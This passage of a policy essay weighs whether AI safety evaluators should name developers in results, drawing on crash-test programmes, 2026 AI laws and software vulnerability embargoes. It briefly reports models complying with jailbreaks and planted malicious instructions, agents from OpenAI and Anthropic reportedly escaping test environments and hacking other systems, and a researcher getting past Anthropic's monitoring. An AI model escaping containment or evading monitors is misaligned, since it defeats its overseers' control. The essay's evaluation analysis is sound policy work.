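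Naming the weak models still does some harm. According to FAR.AI, an attacker may give up or attract attention before finding a model that complies. Someone with little skill is less likely to give up if they know which model to try first. The harm lasts until the developer fixes the weakness, so an embargo would reduce it if the developer used the time to work on a fix.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

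Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to a named comparison. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. Both relaxed some of their models' safeguards so the tests could run. They did this during a commercial dispute in which Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

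OpenAI and Anthropic each published unflattering findings about the other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini, and declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts. But the Claude models did best when a user's requests conflicted with the developer's instructions. Anthropic found that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarised the results.

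OpenAI warned readers against exact comparisons, because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. Ranking Claude and o3 by their raw scores in one jailbreak test would have been wrong, because Claude performed as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader.

The exercise shows that leading developers can agree to a named comparison. It is much weaker evidence about developers further behind, because the terms suited these two companies unusually well. They tested only released models, which outsiders could have tested anyway. Each was examining the other, so neither had much reason to be unfair. Each did better than its rival in some areas. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, and could say that the newer model had already improved on several of the weaknesses.

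A lagging company could expect none of these advantages, except perhaps a newer model. It might come last on nearly every test, and its competitors would gain from publicizing that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which assesses companies by name, described companies below the top performers as far behind on basic transparency, so those companies may well have more to lose from taking part. A year after the joint exercise, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were the two that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. The two companies' willingness to be named is therefore what one would expect if companies take part when they are likely to do well.

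This matters little for released models, which FAR.AI could rank without the developers' agreement. But an evaluator that insists on naming developers may get access to internal models only from the companies with the least to hide.

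## The view that testing should not depend on consent

A carmaker can't keep a car out of a crash test by declining to take part, because the tester can buy one from a dealer. People who want AI testing to work the same way think the debate over rankings should start with whether developers should be able to refuse testing. In their view, evaluators have to choose between getting access to models and naming developers in the results only because developers can refuse, and if they couldn't, evaluators wouldn't need to offer them confidentiality.

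The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a version of this argument in May 2024, around the time the UK AI Safety Institute published its colour-coded results. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the research body objected that government testers could examine models only when companies agreed, and that three of the four major developers had reportedly not given the early access they promised. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

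Evaluators can test products that are already on sale without the developer's consent, or governments can compel companies to give evaluators access. Car crash testers mostly take the first approach and buy the cars they test.

### How crash testers get their cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, runs the US New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). A 1972 law directs the agency to develop information on how well cars protect people in crashes and give it to buyers, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Each year NHTSA picks new models that it expects to sell well or that have changed structurally, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005). It buys them from dealerships with public money. For the 2025 model year it chose 37 models. Together with earlier ratings that still applied, these covered about 87% of new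 vehicles. Ratings appear on new-car labels, and NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Safety Labeling* (2006) provides for the words "Not Rated" where there is no result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers support, runs separate American tests. It tends to choose models with a large market share and usually leaves out expensive niche cars, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2017), though makers can nominate a car. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that the institute buys cars from dealers like any other customer. A maker that asks for a test outside the regular schedule reimburses IIHS for the car.

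Euro NCAP, the European programme, splits the cost between its member organisations and carmakers. Each member pays for tests of at least one model a year, and carmakers may pay for tests of their own cars under the same process, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*. An assessment uses up to four cars. If the model is on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys them anonymously and doesn't tell the carmaker which ones it has until they are at the laboratory. If the model isn't on sale yet, Euro NCAP picks cars at random from early production.

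Makers can still object, and the rules cover some of the ways they might do so. Euro NCAP needs technical data from the maker for several parts of its assessment. Under the *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), a maker that withholds the data gets no score for that part if a member is paying for the test. If the maker is paying, testing can't begin. A maker can also ask Euro NCAP to wait for an updated version of the car, but if the wait pushes publication into a later year, it must take over the cost. If Euro NCAP finds prototype parts in a test car and the maker won't pay for a repeat, Euro NCAP can test a standard car itself and publish what it found.

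The American programme has less power to obtain data. Each year NHTSA requests information from about 21 manufacturers on some 600 models, but responding is voluntary and the manufacturers decide which models to include. Lamborghini, Maserati and Aston Martin models are typically missing, though they sell in such small numbers that NHTSA would be unlikely to choose them for testing anyway.

None of these programmes publishes everything, but each car still receives a public rating under its own name. IIHS accepts some makers' own crash tests in place of its own if they send video and sensor data. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) states that the institute keeps only summary figures for publication and destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating. Companies with no track record at IIHS cannot use most of this scheme. Euro NCAP allows a maker to fix an unexpected fault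 and pay for a retest, as long as it also corrects the production line and the cars it has already built. The new result then replaces the original, which Euro NCAP doesn't publish.

Makers have more influence over what the tests measure. When NHTSA (2025) postponed updates to its programme, its notice described complaints from the industry's trade association that test procedures were unfinished and that the timetable made it hard for makers to take part. After decades of public scores, the association also wanted more comparison, objecting that the update lacked the comparative ratings buyers need to tell one vehicle's safety from another's.

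### The fight over Euro NCAP in 1997

European carmakers were much less welcoming at the start. Their cars had to pass basic legal crash tests, but the results weren't published, so buyers couldn't compare cars. Euro NCAP released its first ratings on 4 February 1997, for seven small cars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) records that the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Opel Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100, a top seller, got one.

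The manufacturers attacked the tests, saying that no car could earn four stars and that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months later Volvo's S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars in that round to do so. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that the Rover 100 went off sale soon after its test results because they had put so many people off.

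By June 2001 SMMT, the British motor industry's trade body, was welcoming new results and praising the UK-built Honda Civic in *Latest NCAP crash tests highlight car safety gains* (2001). Renault used its star ratings in advertisements. At the programme's tenth anniversary, the chief executive of Fiat, whose Punto had received two stars in the first round, said that European manufacturers were proud to be associated with it. By 2017, nine in ten cars sold in Europe had a rating.

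Rover would probably not have agreed to all this in 1996, and the industry as a whole might have refused too. Euro NCAP didn't need permission, so it could wait for the manufacturers to change their minds. They responded first on occupant protection, because buyers cared about their own survival. Naming the cars did much less for pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase. The European Commission called the industry's response on pedestrian protection "very poor". At the time of its assessment, only one car had earned four stars for protecting pedestrians and fewer than 7% had earned three.

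### Stars and injuries

Consent would matter even for a car that anyone can buy if testers needed the maker's help to measure its safety properly. Researchers have checked the accuracy of safety ratings by comparing them with what happened to drivers in real crashes.

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used Swedish police reports of two-car collisions from 1994 to early 2000. They divided the number of crashes in which the driver of the car under study was hurt by the number in which the other driver was hurt. Because both drivers were in the same crash, this controls for much of the difference in crash severity. For severe and fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.61 (127/208) for three-star cars and 0.92 (135/146) for two-star cars.

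Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than two-star or unrated cars. Part of the raw gap came from weight, because the three-star cars were heavier on average and a heavier car protects its driver at the other driver's expense. With the effect of weight fully removed, the risk was 16% lower in three-star cars and 21% lower in four-star cars than in two-star cars. The four-star group had only 59 crashes, and star ratings made no difference to minor injuries. Lie and Tingvall also warned against applying the result to individual models. Lie worked for Sweden's road administration, and the Swedish government had backed Euro NCAP, so this wasn't a disinterested check.

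A much larger Swedish study reached a similar result with newer cars. Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, analysed 202,360 two-car crashes and found that the risk of fatal injury was 40% lower (±16 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower.

Pastor, in *Paired-Comparison Study*, used German data on head-on collisions between two star-rated cars in which somebody was badly hurt or killed. Of the 495 such crashes, 220 allowed a comparison between star levels. Cars with three or four stars did significantly better than cars with one or two. But weight mattered more. A four-star car of 1,500 kg and a one-star car of 2,000 kg did about equally well.

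In the United States, IIHS has studied its own ratings. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, estimated that in head-on crashes the odds of the driver dying were 74% lower in a car rated good than in a similar one rated poor (confidence interval 28% to 91%). A later analysis of 14 years of crashes estimated the reduction in risk at 46%. In 2012, IIHS introduced a harder test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) reports a benefit of 12% across all frontal crashes. The benefit is probably larger in the particular kind of crash that the test imitates, but federal records don't identify those crashes.

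These studies show that an outsider who buys a car can measure something real about its safety. They are weaker evidence that publishing the scores made cars safer. When IIHS began its 2012 test, about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating, and by 2023 virtually all did, which suggests that makers responded. But in Europe, stricter legal standards for front and side impacts took effect in October 1998, soon after the first ratings, and could also have made cars safer. A maker that cares about safety may do well both on the road and in the laboratory without either causing the other. Makers may also design for the test itself.

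### When the maker has to volunteer

Manufacturers normally choose which cars to submit to Bharat NCAP, the crash-test programme that India's government launched in 2023. Its first ratings gave Tata's Harrier and Safari five stars each. Those cars may deserve their ratings, but a manufacturer that expects one star can choose not to submit its car. Requiring the programme to publish every poor result wouldn't solve this, because a manufacturer can crash a few cars privately and enter only the models that do well.

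Euro NCAP also lets makers nominate and pay for their own cars. However, its members can nominate any car on sale, so a maker can cooperate on good terms but can't opt out of testing. If a maker has nominated a new model and it still has no rating six months after the first cars are registered, a member can take over the test.

### AI models tested without permission

Some AI evaluators already test models without depending on the developer's consent. FAR.AI ranked four commercial models that it could access as a customer, and METR occasionally tests models after release without the developer's involvement. METR's public list has 15 entries for evaluations of particular models. METR marks 12 as partnerships, all with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three, all from 2025, cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and are labelled "No company involvement".

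CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also compared three Chinese models from DeepSeek with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The US government has an interest in American models looking better than Chinese ones, but other researchers can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests.

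In CAISI's and METR's evaluations, the kind of evidence affected what developers could keep private more than their cooperation did. CAISI's record gives some support to the idea that developers who cooperate get privacy and those who don't get a public comparison. It tests American companies' unreleased models by agreement, and the public sees little of that work, while DeepSeek came out badly in a public report. But CAISI named the American models in the same report, and METR also publishes its partnership evaluations under the model's name. OpenAI and Anthropic got anonymity on some points in METR's study of four companies, which examined the companies' internal systems.

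A deliberate policy of that sort would have some appeal because it would penalize refusal. But it would also protect companies that take part, even if their products are less safe. Suppose that in the earlier example Elm, which scored 20, signs up for confidential testing, and Dogwood, which scored 50, refuses. The evaluator tests Dogwood's public product and publishes the result. Buyers then avoid Dogwood and may well choose Elm's worse product.

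Chinese models probably feature so heavily because their developers release the weights. An evaluator can download such a model and run it on its own machines, where the developer can't watch the test, change the model or close the account. The evaluator is then in nearly the same position as someone who has bought a car. But this means testing without consent most affects developers who publish their weights, while those who keep them private retain more control. If the results hurt sales, a developer would have one more reason not to release weights, and outsiders could then test less.

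### What an evaluator can't buy

The comparison with cars fails most clearly for internal models. Even when Euro NCAP tests a car before launch, it accepts only production vehicles with full legal approval. It has little need to test earlier prototypes, because a prototype on a private track endangers few people. An AI model can do damage before anyone outside the company can buy it. METR's study of four companies was about this danger, and METR could not have seen the agents working inside those companies through a customer account.

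Euro NCAP also owns the cars it crashes, whereas the customer of a closed AI model only rents access, under terms of service that may forbid attacks on the safeguards. A tester who sends thousands of requests for help with weapons looks much like a criminal, and the developer can suspend either one's account. FAR.AI's ranking shows that such testing is possible, but a developer that disliked the results could make a second round difficult. A legal right to test products on sale would remove that threat and would be a much smaller step than a right to inspect companies.

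AI test results can also go out of date faster than crash test results. Euro NCAP requires test cars to have the latest software and publishes the version number, and a car's structure stays the same after the test. An AI developer can change the filters around a model overnight without changing its name, so a score from March may no longer apply in April. The same ability lets a developer repair every customer's copy at once, whereas a carmaker has to recall vehicles. But it also means that an AI evaluator needs to date its results and repeat its tests, so it depends more on continued access than a crash tester does.

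AI evaluators also lack an equivalent of the police reports that Lie and Tingvall used. Thousands of people are injured in cars every year, so researchers can check whether cars with more stars protect their occupants better. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks with biological weapons that a chatbot's safeguards did or didn't prevent. Without one, a developer that objects to its score can always say the test measures the wrong thing, and the evaluator can't use real-world outcomes to settle the dispute.

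Euro NCAP's treatment of missing data would be easier to adopt. An evaluator could score each company on how well it monitors its internal agents, and give no points to any company that won't supply evidence. A company could then keep its information confidential by accepting a low score. This only works if customers or governments care about the score, and a company that withholds evidence because its monitoring is poor would get the same score as one that monitors well but has lawyers who are cautious about disclosure.

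### What governments can compel in December 2026

Testing internal models without the developer's consent therefore requires legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

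This is far more than a crash tester can do, but it may not cover the systems that matter most here. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission can compel access to products but still needs developers' cooperation to examine their experiments. The Commission also receives the results and has to protect companies' trade secrets. The Act doesn't oblige it to publish a comparison, so the public may learn only that a company is under investigation or has paid a fine.

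California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure instead of government testing. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments. Anyone can read these documents and see which company wrote them. But each company chooses its own tests, so readers can compare policies more easily than results.

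SB 53 requires developers to share the more sensitive material with the state but not with the public. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual report on the incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the companies' details, so customers won't know which developer had the most serious incident.

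California doesn't need developers' consent for these reports, yet it still chose to withhold the names. That counts against the idea that evaluators offer confidentiality only to gain access. Legislators may want to protect trade secrets, or may expect companies to report more candidly when the reports stay private. Even when developers can't refuse to provide evidence, someone still has to decide whether the public sees it.

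New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The public will again be able to compare the frameworks. The incident reports go to the state, which will learn about failures sooner than California would. Faster reporting doesn't produce a common safety score, however.

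Illinois has gone further in checking companies' claims. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. A covered developer that expects to do badly can't opt out, which removes the problem that Bharat NCAP has with nominations. Unlike crash tests, however, the audits may check each company against its own framework. A company with modest promises might then pass more easily than one with ambitious promises, and a public list of passes would mislead buyers about which was safer.

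The US federal government still relies on companies' agreement. In September 2026, a White House official told Axios that the leading companies should work out among themselves what they wanted (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed companies' disclosures but objected that they were "only based on their goodwill".

Later that month companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing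 auditors before they know the standards. The auditors will report to the companies that hired them. Unless the standards also require a common method and publication, the audits could give each board a better view of its own company but leave everyone else unable to tell which of the six is furthest behind.

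## The view that confidentiality should expire

People who want confidentiality to expire would give AI developers the same terms that many security researchers now give software makers. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline. After the deadline, the researcher publishes the details and names the maker, whether or not a fix is ready. Under similar terms, AI developers would see their evaluation results first and have time to act on them, but they couldn't keep them secret permanently.

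Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded security project in the United States, often acts as the go-between. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC starts planning for publication 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch, and tries to share the patch privately with other companies that build on the same code. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway.

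### From secrecy to deadlines

Before deadlines became common, many people in the software industry thought nobody should publish a security flaw until a fix existed, because attackers could also read the announcement. The vendor therefore controlled when the flaw became public. Google's security researchers worked this way for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, many fixes took over six months and some never arrived.

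Other researchers published everything at once, often to force a vendor to act. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that people who find flaws often feel they have no other choice when no responsible body will publish their findings.

On 9 October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a compromise under which it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual cases (CERT/CC 2000). Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the code that shows how to attack a flaw. Customers would therefore learn that a product was unsafe without attackers getting a working tool.

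The 45-day rule is still in force. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a shared technical standard. It negotiates dates with vendors but makes the final decision. It also posts statements from vendors who disagree with its assessment.

### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero set a 90-day disclosure deadline. Yahoo had the same limit in 2015, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120 days. Google (2015) justified deadlines by arguing that skilled attackers often already know about a flaw when Google's researchers find it, so secrecy protects users less than it seems to.

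Early in 2015, Project Zero published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that the companies had not fixed by its deadline. After the resulting controversy, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). From 2021 it also waited 30 days after a fix before releasing technical details, so that users had time to install it. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, Project Zero gave vendors seven days, plus a grace period of up to three days.

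In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of publishing the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The main purpose was to alert companies that build on the vendor's code, because a fix can take a long time to get from a chip maker to people's phones. Willis expected the trial to draw more public attention to unfixed flaws and accepted that some vendors would dislike this, but argued that the notices gave attackers nothing useful. The trial was still running in November 2026.

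Vendors usually meet the deadlines. By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had made 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch. It counts the other 95.5% as fixed in time. Since the 14-day grace period began in February 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 unfixed.

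These figures don't show how quickly the same vendors would have worked without a deadline. Project Zero offers some before-and-after evidence. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But Project Zero doesn't name either vendor, and a lot else about software development can change in seven years. It also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

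### Whether publication speeds up repairs

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of publication more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked flaws, to measure how long vendors took to release patches. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day. If disclosure raised a constant daily chance of 1% to 2.5%, for example, customers' average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

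That would be a large effect, but flaws did not become public at random. A flaw that is easy to discover may also be easy to repair, and a vendor would hurry to fix one that attackers were already using even if nobody announced it. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, so the comparison has to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of severity. Even if publicity does lead to faster patches, a patch released quickly can be a bad one.

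The estimate also concerns flaws that had already become public, whereas a deadline is meant to work earlier, by threatening publication. A vendor that rushes out patches after disclosure probably does take that threat seriously, but it may be rushing mainly because attackers now have the details. An AI developer whose poor score is published doesn't face quite the same emergency.

### How the PHP embargo leaked

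By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing something an outside audit had found. Every possible repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. Nobody had shown a working attack, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on a solution. Work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure".

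On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The repair then became the foundation's top security priority, and the patches came out 71 days later, which would have met a 90-day deadline but not a 60-day one.

The embargo held until about two days before the planned release. Then rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. People kept sharing the video after Calif deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward by a day. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the foundation also accused a firm, Chainguard, of shipping the patch before the agreed time. Chainguard had received it early to prepare its own customers. Shipping it early would let attackers study the fix while most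 PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard didn't respond to Greig's request for comment.

At least one outsider may have known about the flaws even earlier. Amazon recorded an attempt to use them against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before publication, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of them, or whether the attempts it saw would have worked on a real system.

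The damage seems to have been limited. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on its decoy servers by 28 October, but only two successes, both from the same address. Tsai quotes one explanation, that the attack works on a quiet test machine but not on a busy site, where other visitors' requests disturb the memory it relies on. The worst case in Tsai's collection is an apparently AI-assisted campaign that combined one of these attacks with another flaw and took control of 25 servers. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

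The known leaks came from firms inside the embargo, which had grown to include software distributors and several teams of researchers. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, partly because of the risk of leaks. An AI evaluator could keep results secret more easily, since only the evaluator and one developer need to know each result.

### Why deadlines are getting shorter

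Three weeks after the PHP release, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and would cut the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch. A few exceptions remain, mainly for flaws that attackers are already using or that somebody else has made public.

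Silvanovich gives two reasons that concern AI. Language models make it more likely that several people, including criminals, will find the same flaw. They also help attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay as roughly zero. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw was fairly safe because turning one of its reports into a practical attack took considerable work. Both that argument and the case for waiting to publish are now weaker.

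Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cuts the disclosure deadline Anthropic gives other organisations from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The document reports that separate finders are increasingly discovering the same flaws.

Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also warned that teams might fix the flaws it reported before more dangerous ones, or give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Their recent record suggests they will struggle to meet a shorter deadline. By 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 reports from 2026 as closed. Vendors had taken 90 days or less on 54 of them, but 60 or less on only 36 and 30 or less on only 19. They were working to a 90-day limit, though, and might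 have gone faster under a shorter one. Another six reports were overdue, and Project Zero disclosed that five of them were about Android or Pixel products made by Google, its own employer.

Researchers don't always enforce their deadlines. Anthropic admitted that it still hadn't published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

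A researcher who finds a flaw in software already on sale has everything needed to publish it, and the vendor can complain but can't take the finding back. The security firm VulnCheck gives no extensions and won't join any programme that prohibits disclosure, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

FAR.AI was in much the same position when it ranked commercial models and gave frontier developers an unredacted copy before release. An evaluator of internal models, by contrast, depends on the companies for access, as METR does, and might lose the next evaluation if it publishes on time. If Anthropic let deadlines slip for projects whose permission it didn't need, an evaluator with more to lose would be much more tempted to do the same. It could protect itself by putting the publication date in the contract before anybody knows the scores. This would secure one publication, but the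 company could still refuse to sign another contract.

Software embargoes also differ in that they mainly keep technical details from attackers, with much less concern for the vendor's reputation. In its 2025 trial, for example, Project Zero named the vendor within days but kept the details secret for months. An AI evaluator could likewise publish a developer's score at once while withholding the prompts that defeated its safeguards.

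Delaying publication of the developer's name therefore needs its own justification. The best is probably that a delay gives the developer a reason to act quickly, since it can show customers a better result if it repairs its product before publication. The developer also has time to point out mistakes in the test. And a delay keeps attackers from learning which product is weakest until the name is published, though this benefit shrinks as weaknesses become easier to find.

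The comparison with software vulnerabilities is hardest to apply to repairs. A working patch stops the old attack on a server, but a low safety score may summarise thousands of answers that no single change will correct. Elm, the company that scored 20 in the earlier example, could block every prompt the evaluator had used and still have a model that helped anyone who reworded the request. A company that monitors its internal agents poorly may need new software and more staff, which could take longer than any reasonable embargo.

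Some findings about AI resemble software flaws. When METR's researcher got past Anthropic's monitoring, each method exposed a specific weakness that engineers could work on. Some software flaws, like a bad evaluation score, have no straightforward fix. The PHP team found that every repair broke something else. Even ordinary patches cause arguments. Silvanovich says that Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree whether a flaw was fixed, and that publication no longer depends on whether it is. An AI evaluator would be wise to copy this, because a developer could postpone publication indefinitely if both sides first had to agree that a model was safe.

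### An embargo for five developers

Suppose Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm all agree to a test whose results will become public 90 days after they receive them. The schedule might look like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the test | The developers sign a contract that fixes the method and the publication date. The evaluator announces who has signed. |
| Day 0 | Each developer privately receives its score, the evidence and any attacks that worked. |
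| Days 1 to 60 | The developers make repairs and challenge errors. |
| Days 61 to 75 | The evaluator retests them with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. |
| Day 90 | The evaluator publishes both scores by name, with each developer's reply. It withholds attacks that still work. |

The new questions are essential because Elm would otherwise have 60 days to prepare for a test it had already seen. The evaluator would also need to try the new set on a model that hadn't changed, to check that a higher score wasn't just the result of easier questions.

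The evaluator should also publish both the original score and the retest score. Suppose Elm rises from 20 to 60 and Dogwood from 50 to 52. If the evaluator published only the retest scores, Elm would look better than Dogwood, and buyers wouldn't know how dangerous Elm's product had been three months earlier. Publishing only the original scores would give Elm no credit for its repairs. A developer could also repair only the version it submitted for retesting, so the evaluator should retest the product that customers use.

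A contract would need rules for emergencies and departures. If criminals were already exploiting a weakness, the evaluator could shorten the embargo to seven days, as Anthropic does for software. A developer could leave freely before it received its score, but if it left afterwards, the evaluator would announce the withdrawal. Otherwise, a developer could learn during the 90 days that it had done badly and withdraw without the public knowing.

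Elm might well refuse these terms. The evaluator would publish its first score even if Elm fixed every problem, and Elm's lawyers might worry about a dated record showing that the company knew of a danger and kept selling the product. If Elm expected the retest to go badly too, the embargo would only delay the embarrassment. Elm might ask the evaluator to publish only the retest. That would be a significant concession, but the public would still get a named result. If Elm could withdraw silently after seeing its score, however, the deadline would have no force.

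Developers could also have better reasons to object. A full account of an internal model might disclose trade secrets, so the contract would have to limit publication to the score and a short explanation. Ninety days is also a long time in this industry. Elm could launch a new model on day 80 and dismiss the result as out of date. The evaluator could reduce this problem by testing the new model too, but it would need access to it.

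Google and Anthropic would find it awkward to object to deadlines in principle, since both set them for other organisations' software. But they can set those deadlines without the other organisations' consent, whereas an evaluator that wants internal access to Google or Anthropic needs the company's signed agreement.

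## Does silence give a laggard away?

If buyers and regulators assumed that every company that declined a test had a bad score to hide, Elm would gain nothing by declining, and an evaluator could insist on publishing names. Economists have had a formal argument since 1981 that people should assume this, but it depends on strict conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

### The unraveling argument

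Grossman (1981) illustrates the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or silent but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a silent seller has an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the worst that the seller's words allow, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

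This works even for a monopolist that sells to each customer only once. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data on a product and can report or conceal each one. If the buyer can tell that something is missing, they adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

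In the earlier example of five developers, buyers know that the scores are 90, 80, 70, 50 and 20, but not which company earned which. While all five are silent, buyers value each product at the average, 62. Ash does better by proving that it scored 90. The other four now average 55, so Birch gains by publishing its 80. The remaining three average about 47, so Cedar publishes its 70. That leaves Dogwood and Elm with an average of 35, so Dogwood publishes its 50. Buyers now know that Elm scored 20, although neither Elm nor the evaluator has disclosed it.

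The process can stop early if publishing has a cost. If that cost were equivalent to 20 points for each company, Ash, Birch and Cedar would still do better by publishing. Dogwood would get 30 by publishing and 35 by staying silent, so it would stay silent. Buyers would then value Elm's product at 35, which is 15 points more than it is worth.

### Why AI developers may not unravel

Unlike the number of apples, safety has no agreed measure. Grossman notes that a patient can't check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, and the same is true of a developer's claim that a model is its safest yet. A developer can also dispute what a test measures, as Google DeepMind did with FAR.AI's ranking, and most buyers can't judge whether such an objection is fair or an excuse.

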